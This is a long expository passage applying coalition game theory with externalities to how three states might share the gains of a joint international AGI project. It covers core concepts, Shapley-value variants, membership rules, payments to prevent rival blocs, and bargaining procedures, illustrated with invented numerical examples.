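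A and B can earn 80 on their own, so they would leave if C got more than 20 of the total 100. B can also get at most 20, because A and C can earn 80 too. B and C can earn 36, so A can get at most 64. A's share must therefore be between 60 and 64, whatever anyone expects outsiders to do.

Under the delta conjecture, A expects only 20 on its own, so it accepts this range. For example, the division 62, 19 and 19 is stable. Under the gamma conjecture, A demands 70, while B and C together demand 36. These demands add up to 106, more than the 100 available, so the gamma core is empty.

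These two demands can never be realised together, because A earns 70 only if B and C are apart, and B and C earn 36 only if they are together. The gamma core includes both because it tests each departure separately, assuming that B and C split up when A leaves but stay together when they leave themselves.

A general test for whether a core is empty comes from Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley, and Abe and Funaki, in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Non-Emptiness of the Core*, extend it to optimistic and pessimistic expectations in partition-function games. For three states it consists of five sums, none of which may exceed the worth of the full coalition:

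| Sum of demands | If outsiders scatter | If outsiders unite |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 90 | 36 |
| A + BC | 106 | 56 |
| B + AC | 90 | 88 |
| C + AB | 90 | 88 |
| Half of (AB + AC + BC) | 98 | 98 |

The last row takes half the total because each state belongs to two of the three pairs. Only the 106 is above 100.

Under the recursive conjecture, a stable division exists. If A leaves, B and C can earn 36 together but only 20 apart, so they will merge and A should expect 20. If B leaves, A and C earn 80 whether they merge or not, so B could get either 8 or 10. B gets at least 16 in any division that no pair would leave, so it would not gain by leaving in either case.

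The recursive and delta conjectures can give different results. If B and C could earn only 18 by merging, they would have no reason to merge, and A could expect 70. A division such as 72, 14 and 14 would then be stable, but 62, 19 and 19 would not. Under the alpha and delta conjectures, A would still expect only 20, although B and C would have to give up 2 points between them to hold A to 20.

Recursion can also fail to give an answer. Suppose a fourth state leaves, and the remaining three can earn 6 together or 5 as any pair. However they divide the 6, some pair gets 4 or less and would gain by leaving, so the smaller game has an empty core and yields no prediction. Huang and Sjöström's version of the recursive core does not exist in such cases. Kóczy, in *The Core of a Partition Function Game*, instead lets the departing group consider every possible response and expect either the best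 or the worst of them. The resulting optimistic and pessimistic recursive cores always lie between the cores for unrestricted optimism and unrestricted pessimism. In the variant of the three-state example, unrestricted optimism leaves no stable division, while the other three cores all allow A to receive between 60 and 64.

### How likely must a rival bloc be?

A government would rarely be certain that its former partners would unite or that they would split up. If A thinks that B and C will merge with probability p, it expects 70 − 50p from leaving. The most it can get in the full coalition is 64, so a stable division exists only if

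70 − 50p ≤ 64, which means p ≥ 12%.

A will accept the division 62, 19 and 19 only if it thinks the chance of a merger is at least 16%. If it thinks the chance is at least 20%, its exact estimate doesn't affect the outcome, because it would accept even 60.

The threshold depends on how much B and C can earn together. If they could earn 40 instead of 36, A's share could be at most 60, and A would have to think a merger at least 20% likely. A stronger rival bloc makes a stable division harder to find, unless A also thinks the bloc is more likely to form.

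The threat of a merger between B and C keeps A in the project here. If the treaty barred B and C from merging after A left, and A believed they would obey, A would leave. A also has a reason to sound sceptical about the merger, because the lowest share it will accept rises from 60 to 64 as p falls from 20% to 12%. If A claimed that p was below 12%, B and C would leave rather than meet its demand.

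Caution has much the same effect as a higher probability. Kóczy's risk-based core separates what a group believes about the outsiders from how heavily it weighs the bad outcomes. One of his measures, borrowed from finance, ignores everything but the worst quarter of cases. Suppose A puts the chance of a merger at 5%. Its expected worth alone is 67.50, which is too high for a stable division. But the worst quarter of cases consists of this 5%, in which A earns 20, and another 20%, in which it earns 70. The average over these cases is

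(5% × 20 + 20% × 70) / 25% = 60.

A government that judged its prospects this way would stay for 60. The probability it must assign to a merger falls from 12% to 3%. Kóczy proves that the core never shrinks when players become more cautious, but does not say where their probabilities should come from.

*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* examines which beliefs would guarantee a stable division among any number of players. Its results cover only symmetric games, in which coalitions of the same size in the same partition earn the same amount. It considers an equal split as the candidate for a stable division. When a game grows from n players to n + 1 and the total stays the same, each equal share falls to n/(n + 1) of what it was. Equal shares therefore remain stable if the amount any departing group expects falls by at least the same proportion. With four states instead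 of three, that amount would have to fall by at least a quarter.

With positive externalities, such a division can exist if a departing group thinks that large outside blocs become less likely as the number of outsiders grows. The paper justifies this belief by the difficulty of coordinating many players. With negative externalities, stability requires the group to think the opposite, that more outsiders are relatively more likely to end up in a few blocs. The difficulty of coordination is then an argument against that belief.

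The paper only sketches the negative case, where beliefs about outsiders aren't always enough to keep members from leaving. Suppose three equal states earn 20 each when separate, any pair earns 70 and leaves the third with 10, and all three together earn 100. Any division of the 100 gives some pair at most 66.67, so that pair would leave to earn 70. Its beliefs about outsiders can't change this, because a single outsider can organise in only one way.

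The problem with A also doesn't arise when the states are equal. If three equal states earn the most by working together, each can earn at most a third of that total when all three are separate. With negative externalities, a state that leaves does best when the other two also stay separate, so it would never leave an equal split. A can demand 70 only because it is so much stronger than B and C, and a result about equal players is of little use for understanding such a leader.

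### Can one do without a conjecture?

*A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* (Chander, 2015) proposes the strong core, which doesn't assume any particular response from outsiders. The strong core is the set of divisions to which no group has an objection. A group has an objection if there is any partition in which it earns more than the division gives it and no coalition of two or more members is worse off.

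State A can object to the earlier division of 62, 19 and 19 by pointing to the partition in which all three states are separate. A would then earn 70 instead of 62, while B and C would drop from 19 to 10 each. But B and C are single states in that partition, so their losses don't count and the objection stands. Every other division also faces an objection, so the strong core is empty.

Chander proves that the strong core equals the gamma core in every game with negative externalities. The strong core's definition contains no conjecture, but in these games it gives the same result as the most hopeful conjecture. It also has the same weakness, because A's objection succeeds only if B and C stay apart, even though they could earn 16 more by merging.

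Chander illustrates how the strong core differs from the delta core with a similar game. Three players earn 15 together, and any pair earns 9 and leaves the third with 1. When all are separate, player 3 earns 9 and the others earn 2 each. Player 3 demands 9, and players 1 and 2 together demand another 9, so the strong core is empty. An equal split is stable under the delta conjecture. In this game, player 3 and a partner lose 2 by merging, but the strong core can be empty without such a loss. It is also empty in the three-state variant, where no merger makes the merging states worse off.

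With five or more players and mixed externalities, the strong core can rule out divisions that the gamma core allows. In another of Chander's examples, five players earn 13 together. A departing group earns 2.4 per member if everyone outside it acts alone, so equal shares of 2.6 are in the gamma core. But if two pairs form at the same time, each pair earns 6, more than the 5.2 it gets from equal shares. Neither pair would leave under the gamma conjecture, because each expects the other to break up and so expects to earn only 4.8.

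### Members who look only one step ahead

Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, study players who consider only the immediate result of a move. When a group forms, the partners its members left behind become single players, and coalitions that lost nobody stay as they are. For a group that leaves the full coalition, this rule is the gamma conjecture. Their model has no side payments, so each player ranks the possible partitions.

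To apply this to the variant, suppose that the treaty fixes the shares at 62, 19 and 19, that B and C would split their 36 equally, and that a partner of A would get 10 of their 80. The states then go round in a circle:

| Situation | A | B | C | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 62 | 19 | 19 | A leaves, expecting 70 |
| All separate | 70 | 10 | 10 | B and C merge |
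| B and C against A | 20 | 18 | 18 | All three reunite |

A would not start this process if it could foresee the second step. Bonifacio and colleagues give an example with the same flaw, in which three players keep changing partners because the player left out of any pair can tempt one of its members away.

They also find conditions that rule out such a cycle. The simplest is that everyone ranks the same partition first. More generally, all players may agree on which few partitions are best but disagree about their order, provided that, for any two of these partitions, each contains a coalition that prefers it to the other. The core then consists of exactly these partitions.

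Several of their further results assume that each player cares first about who is in its own coalition and only then about how the others are organised. A doesn't meet this condition, because it prefers being alone to the full coalition if B and C are apart, but prefers the full coalition if B and C are together. The better-understood theory of games without externalities is a poor guide when the arrangement of outsiders matters this much.

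### Do the Shapley values pass the test?

In the original three-state example, the externality-free, averaging and merged-outsiders values are all stable under both the gamma and the delta conjecture. In the variant, most of the extensions of the Shapley value fail:

| Value | A's share | B's and C's shares | Who would leave even if outsiders unite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 68 | 16 each | B and C, who get 32 and could earn 36 |
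| Averaging | 60 | 20 each | Nobody |
| Merged-outsiders | 52 | 24 each | A with B or C, who get 76 and could earn 80 |
| Myerson | 36 | 32 each | A with B or C, who get 68 and could earn 80 |

If the states compute a Shapley value with weight p on a merger of outsiders, A's share is 68 − 16p. If they also use p as their belief about what would happen after a departure, the division is stable only when p is between 25% and 50%. Below that range, B and C together get less than they could by leaving as a pair, and above it the same is true of A and a single partner. A negotiator who chose this formula for its fairness would still have to check that no pair would gain by leaving, and a pair's worth is the same under every conjecture about outsiders.

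### When every merger pays but the full coalition is wasteful

The core presupposes that the full coalition is worth forming. Without externalities, superadditivity ensures this, because if no merger lowers the combined value of the groups that merge, the players can merge step by step and the total never falls. *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities* (Hafalir 2007) showed that this reasoning fails when mergers affect outsiders.

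Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three separate states earn 10 each. Any two that merge earn 21 together and leave the third with 1, and all three together earn 25. The first merger raises its members' combined earnings by 1, and the second, when the pair joins with the third state, raises the combined earnings of all three by 3. Yet the three states started with 30 and end up with 25, because the first merger reduced the outsider's earnings by 9.

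No division of the 25 is stable, either. Any two states could leave with 21, so a stable division would have to give them at least that much, leaving at most 4 for the third. This limit applies to each state, so the three shares could total at most 12. Staying separate isn't stable if two states can merge before the third reacts, because any pair would gain by merging.

A full coalition may not be able to earn 30 simply by keeping its members' programmes running separately. Huang and Sjöström recall Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze's explanation that acting together may itself be difficult, costly or illegal. A joint AGI project that kept three independent laboratories could perhaps preserve what the states achieved apart, but one that had to move everyone to one site and agree on one technical approach might not. Anyone assessing a proposed project should therefore ask whether it does better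 than the situation in which nobody has merged, as well as whether the last country to join adds something.

### Convexity

Hafalir's remedy is a stronger condition called convexity, which requires the gains from joining to grow with the coalition. Abe (2017), in *Population Monotonic Allocation Schemes for Games with Externalities*, states it for any two coalitions S and T:

w(S and T merged) + w(their common members) ≥ w(S) + w(T)

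The players outside both coalitions keep the same arrangement throughout. When S stands alone, the members of T who are not in S form a bloc, and when T stands alone, the members of S who are not in T do so. When the players who belong to both stand alone, the rest of S forms one bloc and the rest of T forms another.

With S = AB and T = AC, this means

w(ABC) + w(A) ≥ w(AB) + w(AC),

where w(A) is A's worth when B and C are separate. Put differently, C must add at least as much to A and B together as it adds to A alone. In the wasteful game the left side is 25 + 10 = 35 and the right side is 42, so the condition fails.

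It is easy to see why convexity prevents such waste among three states. If S and T have no members in common, the condition says that their merger doesn't lose anything. So w(AB) is at least w(A) + w(B), and w(AC) is at least w(A) + w(C), with all single worths taken from the case in which everyone is separate. Substituting these into the inequality above and subtracting w(A) from both sides gives

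w(ABC) ≥ w(A) + w(B) + w(C).

Hafalir proves that convexity makes the full coalition efficient for any number of players, and that a suitably defined core then contains at least one division. According to Abe, this is true if a group that leaves expects outsiders to scatter or to organise in the way that hurts it most, but not under every conjecture. In one of his examples, three players earn nothing when separate. Any pair earns 2, the player facing a pair also earns 2, and all three together earn 5. The game is convex, but if each player expects the other two to unite when it leaves, each demands at least 2, and the total of 6 exceeds the 5 available. Externalities are positive here, so expecting the others to unite is the optimistic conjecture.

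Abe proposes another kind of convexity that guarantees a stable division under every conjecture. It compares the merged coalition's worth in its worst case with the worths of S, T and their common members in their best cases. With A on one side and B and C on the other, this condition would require the full coalition to earn at least 70 + 36 = 106 in the variant, the same sum that made the gamma core empty.

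*On Convexity in Cooperative Games with Externalities* (Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues, 2021) also compares coalitions that stand in different partitions. It counts an embedded coalition as larger if it has more members or if its outsiders are more divided. It calls a game convex if a larger embedded coalition always gains at least as much as a smaller one when a lone state joins it and when an outside bloc splits in two. Every game that meets this definition also meets Hafalir's, but not the other way round.

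They prove that only games with negative externalities, or none, can be convex in this sense. An empty coalition earns nothing however the players organise, so it gains nothing when a bloc of outsiders splits. Convexity requires any larger coalition to gain at least as much from the split, so a split can never hurt it and a merger of outsiders can never help it. The result depends heavily on the decision to rank a coalition with divided outsiders as the larger one. Negative externalities don't guarantee convexity, since the variant and the wasteful game both have them and neither is convex under either definition.

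Alonso-Meijide and colleagues show that in games that are convex in this newer sense, the externality-free value is in the core whether a departing group expects the best or the worst. The original three-state example narrowly fails to meet either definition, because C adds 32 when it joins A but only 28 when it joins A and B. Its externality-free value is still stable under every conjecture, so convexity is sufficient but not necessary for stability.

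## Do harmful rival blocs make countries join, stay out or get shut out?

A division in the core keeps the full coalition together once it exists, but countries must first decide whether to join, and members whether to admit them. Economists who study treaties and cartels usually check a coalition for two kinds of stability:

- Internal stability: no member would earn more by leaving while the other members stay together.
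- External stability: no outsider would earn more by joining.

Both conditions consider one player at a time, and both depend on how the coalition divides its worth. If the members can agree on any division, a coalition S can be internally stable as long as

w(S, κ) ≥ the sum, over every member i, of w(i, κ_i)

where κ_i is the partition that results if i leaves S on its own. In other words, there must be enough to give every member what it could get by leaving.

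### Staying out of a public good

The public-good example from de Clippel and Serrano has positive externalities. Three players earn 24 together, players 1 and 2 earn 12 as a pair, and the other pairs earn 13 and 14. A player on their own gets 9 if the other two form a pair and nothing if they don't. The example also appears in earlier work by Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra, and by Eric Maskin, who used it in an argument about bargaining.

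Each player can get 9 by leaving the full coalition, so keeping all three would take 27, but they have only 24. If they split the 24 equally, each gets 8 and would gain 1 by leaving. A departure reduces the total to between 21 and 23, depending on who leaves.

The remaining pair could threaten to split up, which would leave the free-rider with nothing. But they would lose at least 12 by doing so, so the free-rider has little reason to believe the threat.

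A pair on its own is more stable, because its members would earn nothing apart and the outsider prefers the 9 it already gets to an equal share of 8. Players 1 and 2 could offer player 3 10 and still gain, since they would have 14 between them instead of 12. But if they split the 14 equally, each gets only 7 and would do better to leave and free-ride.

The full coalition can survive if fewer players can free-ride. In a variant from de Clippel and Serrano, player 1 earns 9 by staying out while the other two cooperate, but player 2 or 3 would earn nothing by doing the same. Player 1 will stay for a share of at least 9, and whether it gets that much depends on the assumption about outsiders. The externality-free value gives it 7.5, the averaging value gives it exactly 9, and the merged-outsiders value gives it 10.5.

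Free-riding may also be short-lived if agreements are temporary. In a similar game from Ray and Vohra, three players earn 12 each if they all cooperate and 6 each if they all act alone. If one leaves, it gets 16 and the other two, who stay together, get 7 each. If agreements last for one period, those two can then split up, accept 6 each for a while, and bring everyone back together.

A player who leaves gets 16 in one period and 6 in the next, instead of 12 in both. Leaving isn't worthwhile if players value a payoff in the next period at more than two thirds of the same payoff now. But if the player who leaves gets 19 instead of 16, leaving is always worthwhile. The players then keep leaving, splitting up and reuniting, and earn an average of 9.67 each.

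### Joining to avoid being left out

In the three-state example, A would get 20 by leaving the full coalition, and B or C would get 8 by leaving. These amounts add up to 36, so the states have another 64 to distribute as they like. Even equal shares are internally stable, because each state gets 33.33, which is more than it would get by leaving.

Negative externalities give countries more reason to join as others join. A would refuse any share below 40 while B and C are separate, but would accept anything above 20 once they have merged. B and C have less reason to fear being left out, because a merger of the other two lowers the outsider's payoff by only 2. They would join mainly because the full coalition is worth so much.

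Fear of being left out can also hold a bad coalition together. Ray and Vohra describe three players who earn 6 each when separate. Any two can form a partnership, which leaves the third with nothing. Players 2 and 3 would earn 10 each as partners, but if either of them partnered with player 1, both partners would earn only 5.

Suppose players 1 and 2 are already partners. Both would be better off if all three were separate, but player 1 won't agree to end the partnership, because players 2 and 3 would then form their own. Ray and Vohra show that the bad partnership lasts if agreements are binding and the players are patient enough. A country might stay in a poorly designed AGI project for the same reason.

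### Shutting a state out

Suppose A and B have formed a project and C asks to join. If members get equal shares, A and B get 36 each without C but only 33.33 with it. C would gain 25.33 by joining, so the pair is not externally stable. But A and B will refuse if they can. An externally unstable coalition grows only if outsiders can join without permission or its members also gain from admitting them.

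Another weakness of equal shares is that A may refuse to pair with B. A would get 36 in the pair, compared with 40 when all three states are separate, so it would accept only if it thought B and C were at least 20% likely to merge otherwise.

Shutting C out is wasteful, since the three states earn 80 in total with C outside and 100 with C inside. Negotiated shares can remove the motive to exclude C. A and B need at least 72 between them and C needs at least 8, so all three can gain from an agreement that gives C between 8 and 28. For example, C could get 18, and A and B 41 each.

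Dividing the project's worth in proportion to computing resources also leaves A and B better off with C in the project. They get 48 and 24 without C, and 50 and 25 with it, because the project's worth per unit of resources rises from 24 to 25. C gets 25 instead of 8. Forethought's plan to distribute profit in proportion to investment would therefore give existing members less reason to shut out newcomers than equal shares would, provided that each newcomer raises the return on everyone's investment.

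The idea that negotiators with full information and binding agreements will find such a bargain goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, argues that they often won't, because some of them can form a smaller coalition that profits from an inefficient outcome.

### Open and exclusive membership

Yi's *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* compares two membership rules for joint ventures in which firms pool their productive assets but still compete for customers. Larger ventures give their members lower costs, so a merger of two ventures hurts every firm outside it.

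With open membership, a firm can join any venture without its members' consent. The only stable result is a venture of the whole industry, because a member of the smallest venture can always gain by moving to a larger one. With exclusive membership, a venture forms only if all its members agree. They often leave some firms out, because a newcomer contributes only its own assets but gains access to everyone's, so its costs fall by more than theirs.

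In Yi's simplest case, which comes from Bloch, membership in a venture of n firms lowers a firm's unit cost by n. Let N be the number of firms in the industry, and d the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and a firm's initial unit cost. A member's profit is then

(d + (N + 1)n − the sum of the squares of all the ventures' sizes)² / (N + 1)².

The larger venture ends up with (3N + 1)/4 of the firms, or seven out of nine. If d is 40, the profits are as follows:

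| | Each of the seven firms | Each of the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A venture of seven and a venture of two | 32.49 | 0.49 | 228.41 |
| One venture of all nine | 24.01 | 24.01 | 216.09 |

An entry fee can't solve this problem because the two outsiders would gain 47.04 between them by joining, while the seven insiders would lose 59.36. Total profit falls because stronger competition passes much of the cost saving on to customers, but in the three-state example the total rises from 80 to 100 when C joins. Yi's result is more relevant when countries share chips and models but still compete to sell AI services.

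The number of firms left out depends on the returns to pooling. If the saving grows with the tenth power of a venture's size, all firms join in industries of up to 14 firms. If each additional firm lowers costs by less than the one before, there can be several rival ventures. Strongly increasing returns make a rival bloc dangerous to outsiders, but they also give insiders more reason to let outsiders in.

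Governments sometimes push for wider membership. In 1993 three research ventures competing to set the American standard for high-definition television merged at the strong urging of the Federal Communications Commission. The Commission said that a joint design would combine the best features of the separate ones. In another case, Dean Witter alleged that the credit card venture Visa had harmed it by refusing it membership. Visa replied that it had to protect its past investments in its network. The founders of an AGI project could give the same reason for refusing a country that asked to join late.

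*Stable coalition structures with externalities* (1997), also by Yi, examines membership rules in coalition games more generally. The results differ when externalities are positive, because outsiders may not want to join. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* covers research that largely benefits non-members too. A coalition of all firms would be best for society, but free-riding makes it rare under both membership rules.

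| | Open membership | Exclusive membership |
|---|---|---|
| Negative externalities (ventures that lower members' costs) | All firms join | Members usually leave some firms out |
| Positive externalities (research with large spillovers) | Some firms usually stay out | Some firms usually stay out, but coalitions are more concentrated |

Finus and Rundshagen (2009), in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, found that when externalities are positive, agreements are easier to sustain if membership is exclusive, and easier still if forming a coalition requires more consensus. One reason may be that a player who needs others' consent has fewer ways to upset an existing agreement.

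Belleflamme shows that the case for open membership depends on firms being identical. If firms differ, two rival associations can be stable, with each firm in the one that suits it better. States differ too, but in the three-state example open membership and equal shares still lead to the full coalition, because from any other partition at least one state would gain by joining another state or a pair. But A would get only 33.33, so it would probably insist on a veto over new members or a larger share before signing.

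### Paying to prevent a rival bloc

If all three states are separate, A would pay up to 20 to keep B and C apart, because their merger would reduce A's payoff by 20.

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, study payments of this kind. Their main example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but worried that other countries might get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons and received large payments from both. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons, and a further $200 million.

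In their model, a seller owns one item. Each buyer knows what the item is worth to it and how much it would lose if a particular rival got the item instead. A buyer can refuse to take part in the sale, but a rival's purchase would still harm it. The seller's best strategy is to announce that if any buyer refuses, the item will go to the rival whose ownership would harm that buyer most. Every buyer will then pay to prevent that outcome.

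If every possible sale would harm the other buyers more than it would benefit the purchaser, the seller does best by collecting these payments and keeping the item. Otherwise it sells to the buyer whose gain exceeds the harm to the others by the most. Each other buyer pays the difference between the harm it feared most and the harm it actually suffers.

We can apply this to the three-state example by treating C's programme as the item for sale. Suppose first that A and C are political enemies and could never merge. C can threaten to merge with B unless A pays it 20. If A believes the threat and pays, C ends up with 30, A with 20 and B with 10. A is no better off than if B and C had merged.

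C can demand even more if it is willing to join either state, but only one merger can take place. A and C earn 72 together. C can offer to join A in return for 52 and threaten to join B if A refuses. A would get 20 whether it accepts or refuses, so C could take almost three quarters of the pair's earnings, even though it earns only 10 alone.

### Would A believe the threat?

These results assume that C can commit to carrying out its threat. Jehiel and colleagues assume the same of their seller, as does most of the literature on auction design. Without that commitment, C's demand for 52 is not credible. If A refuses, C can expect about 10 from merging with B, but A would still pay up to 32 for a partnership, the difference between 72 and the 40 it earns alone. C would therefore do better to return to A with a lower demand than to join B.

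The threat that B and C will merge just to hurt A is also weak, because they gain nothing by it. The threat is more credible in the variant used to test the core, where B and C earn 36 if they merge and a total of 20 if they stay apart. They would then merge even if they had no wish to harm A, and A would lose 50. If A paid them more than 16 but less than 50 in total to stay apart, all three could be better off than under the merger, although the full coalition would still earn more.

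A could also defeat C's demand for 20 by making a small payment to B to turn C down. B gets 10 on its own, so if A offers it 1 more for staying separate, C has to offer B more than 11 of the 20 they would earn together. That would leave C with less than 9, when it could get 10 alone. Jehiel and colleagues similarly find that buyers can usually do better if they can pay each other, although a seller who anticipates this can design the sale to break up their agreement. They think some collusion between the United States and Russia is likely, but find it harder to imagine the United States credibly agreeing to pay potential buyers in the Middle East not to buy.

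B and C could also ask A for money again the following year. Dismantling a programme prevents this, at least until it is rebuilt. If C gave up its programme, A would compete only against B. With an 80% chance of winning and an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, A would be worth 64 instead of 40, and B would be worth 16 instead of 10. A and B would gain 30 in total and C would lose 10, so both could afford to contribute to a payment that C would accept. *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu, 2006) extends the auction model to cases where the seller can destroy the item, either because nobody has bought it or as a threat against buyers who refuse to take part.

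The states would also have to know how much harm a merger would do. Jehiel and colleagues consider a case in which only the buyer knows how much harm its purchase would do. The seller can then consider only the average harm. It may sell to a buyer who would do unusually great harm, or refuse a sale that would do more good than harm. A government that can't judge what a rival bloc would achieve could make either mistake.

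### How AGI proposals treat outsiders

Forethought's project would build AGI, while Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to halt the research that leads to superintelligence. The two proposals treat outsiders differently:

| | Forethought | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Nine democracies, with 52% of the equity for the United States | The United States and China, each with a veto |
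| Who can join | Any country that invests and accepts the rules, unless members vote to exclude it | As many countries as possible |
| What cooperative non-members get | 10% of the equity, restricted access to AI models, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty | No separate status |
| What other non-members face | Exclusion from all AI-related trade | A ban on AI chip exports, sanctions, and disruption of dangerous projects if necessary |

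Forethought's rule is close to open membership, but members can reject an applicant by a two-thirds vote, even if it is willing to pay and obey the rules. The nine founders together hold 67% of the equity, so they could exclude a country over everyone else's objections. The United States holds enough to block any exclusion. Forethought also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, though Taiwan could apply later.

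Forethought expects the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States, because this would give them more bargaining power. In the three-state example, B and C lose nothing by merging first. If A then negotiated with the merged pair as an equal, its share would be 50, compared with 60.67 under the externality-free value.

Forethought also lists threats that these countries could make. Those that supply essential chip-making equipment could refuse to sell it to the United States, or sell it to China instead. Together they could build a rival project, which Forethought calls an "Airbus for AGI". Forethought thinks that such threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would keep most of the control anyway. The three-state example supports this argument, because A would give up as much as 2 to prevent B and C from merging against it,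 even if it thought the chance of a merger was only 10%.

Forethought's project sets aside 10% of its equity for outside countries in good standing, meaning those that don't train frontier models without permission and don't attack members. This is in effect a payment not to race. If C accepted a tenth of the proceeds to stop its programme, it would get 10 instead of 8, and A and B would keep 90 instead of 72. But Forethought spreads the 10% over all countries in good standing, half of it equally and half by population, so even China would get only about 1% of the equity. That may satisfy a country with no AI programme, but not one that thinks it has a serious chance of winning the race.

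A halt has a different membership problem. If superintelligence would threaten everyone, every country benefits when others stop, even if it carries on itself. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. They expect most countries to join once they understand the danger, and propose sanctions for those that don't. In the public-good example, a small penalty of 1 for leaving reduces the value of free-riding from 9 to 8, so the 24 available is just enough to keep everyone in. Sanctions must be credible too, and a ban on chip exports also costs the exporters money.

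A reward for members can have the same effect as a penalty on outsiders. *Impact of social externalities on the formation of an international environmental agreement* models developed and developing countries and adds benefits that only signatories receive. Any internally stable coalition then grows until it includes every country. In the public-good example, an extra benefit of 1 for each member would be enough.

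Sharing the benefits of AI could encourage countries to join a coalition or discourage them from joining. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, gives several reasons for leading states to share. They could offer access to AI systems only to countries that adopt common safety standards, which rewards cooperation. They could also share to make losing a race seem less harmful, which might make the race less intense but would make it easier to stay outside a coalition.

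Suppose the risks stay the same, but the winner of the race must give the loser 20 of its prize of 100 if no disaster occurs. B or C would then get 20.8 rather than 8 by leaving the full coalition, while A would still get 20. The total needed to keep everyone in would rise from 36 to 61.6, or to the full 100 if the winner had to give up half of the prize. A less risky race would make staying outside even more attractive.

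Clare and colleagues warn that sharing could also spread dangerous capabilities, or make recipients dependent on a foreign supplier that can put pressure on them. Outsiders would also have to trust the project to keep sharing with them once it had AGI and no longer needed their cooperation. Forethought's plan would give each founding member part of the encrypted model and a kill switch for the data centres, to protect them against a takeover by the United States. Non-members in good standing would not have these protections.

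## Would actual bargaining lead to these divisions?

An axiom can justify a division without explaining how negotiators would arrive at it. To study how they might, economists specify the rules of a negotiation, such as who may make an offer and what happens if the others refuse. They then work backwards from the last move to find what rational players would do at each earlier one. Several such procedures lead to the same values as the axioms. The resulting value depends mainly on what the states can do after a refusal.

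### After a refusal

*Bidding with Coalitional Externalities* (Ju and Wettstein, 2025) describes four procedures that all begin with an auction for the right to propose. Each state bids a sum, possibly negative, to each of the others. The state with the highest net bid (what it bids minus what the others bid to it) becomes the proposer. It pays its bids and then offers each of the others a payment for joining the full coalition. If both accept, the proposer collects the 100 and pays them. If either refuses, the proposer steps aside while the other two go through the same steps.

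In one version, a state that has stepped aside can make one more offer if the other two reach an agreement. If they don't, it has to stay on its own.

Suppose B wins the auction. If A and C turn down its offer, they will have 72 to divide. A could earn 40 and C 10 if their own talks failed, so they would split the other 22 equally and get 51 and 21. B therefore has to offer them these amounts, which leaves it with 28. In the auction it has also paid A 9.67 and received 1.33 from C, so it ends up with 19.67. A gets 60.67 and C gets 19.67. The bids adjust so that each state's total is the same whichever state wins the auction, and these totals equal the externality-free value.

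A earns 40 after turning down both B and C because the rules keep rejected states apart, so A faces two separate rivals. In another version, rejected states can regroup, and the first to step aside makes the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer to form a bloc. A would then earn only 20 after turning down B and C, while C would earn 8 against a bloc of A and B. A and C would split their 72 into 42 for A and 30 for C, and the final shares would be the merged-outsiders value. Ju and Wettstein compare this regrouping to a politician quitting a party and founding a new one with his or her followers.

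No bloc forms under either rule, because the proposer always makes an offer that the others accept. The rule matters only because everyone can foresee what would follow a refusal.

Who makes the second offer matters even more. Suppose A has stepped aside and B and C have agreed to work together. If A makes the next offer, it can pay them the 20 they would earn without it and keep 80 for itself. If B makes the offer, it can pay A the 20 that A would earn alone, leaving 80 for B and C.

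| What happens after a refusal | Resulting value | A's share | B's and C's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rejected state makes the second offer | Externality-free | 60.67 | 19.67 each |
| Rejected states can form a bloc | Merged-outsiders | 54.67 | 22.67 each |
| The rejected state and the leader of the others bid for the second offer | Consensus | 54 | 23 each |
| The leader of the others makes the second offer | Expected stand-alone | 47.33 | 26.33 each |

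The expected stand-alone value depends only on the worth of the full coalition and what single states earn. The consensus value is the average of the expected stand-alone value and the externality-free value. A loses 13.33 points if the right to make the second offer passes from the rejected state to the others, but only 6 if the merged-outsiders value replaces the externality-free value. A government preparing for talks might therefore want to consider the rules for making offers as carefully as the formula for dividing the gains.

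Ju and Wettstein also suggest tossing a coin after each refusal to decide whether rejected states can regroup. This leads to the average of the externality-free and merged-outsiders values. With three states, that average is the averaging value, so A gets 57.67.

The earlier *Efficient Bidding with Externalities* (Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2006) also lets players bid for the right to propose, but adds a stage in which coalitions form. The resulting division depends on how the designer chooses to average over the outsiders' arrangements. The paper uses slightly different mechanisms for negative and positive externalities, so the negotiators must know the sign before they start. Neither mechanism is designed for games with both signs, such as the variant in which an even race is 90% safe. Ju and Wettstein's procedures do allow such games.

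### A tie that decides 6.67 points

Ju and Wettstein's procedures require that a single state and a coalition never lose by merging. The three-state example only just meets this condition, because B and C earn 20 whether they merge or not. If A has turned both of them down, B and C have no particular reason to form a bloc against it. If they stayed apart, A would earn 40, and its final share under the regrouping rule would be 61.33 instead of 54.67.

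The same tie arises in *Rational bargaining in games with coalitional externalities* (2015), by Borm, Ju and Wettstein, which tries to predict what outsiders will do. As Macho-Stadler and colleagues describe the method, a coalition first decides how to organise its own members. The outsiders then choose the arrangement that gives them the most in total or, if two are equally good for them, the one that is worse for the coalition. Each coalition's resulting worth then goes into the ordinary Shapley formula.

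| Coalition | What the outsiders do | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | B and C earn 20 either way, so they merge to hurt A | 20 |
| B | A and C merge, because they earn 72 together and 50 apart | 8 |
| C | A and B merge for the same reason | 8 |
| A and B, or A and C | A single outsider has no choice | 72 |
| B and C | A has no choice | 20 |
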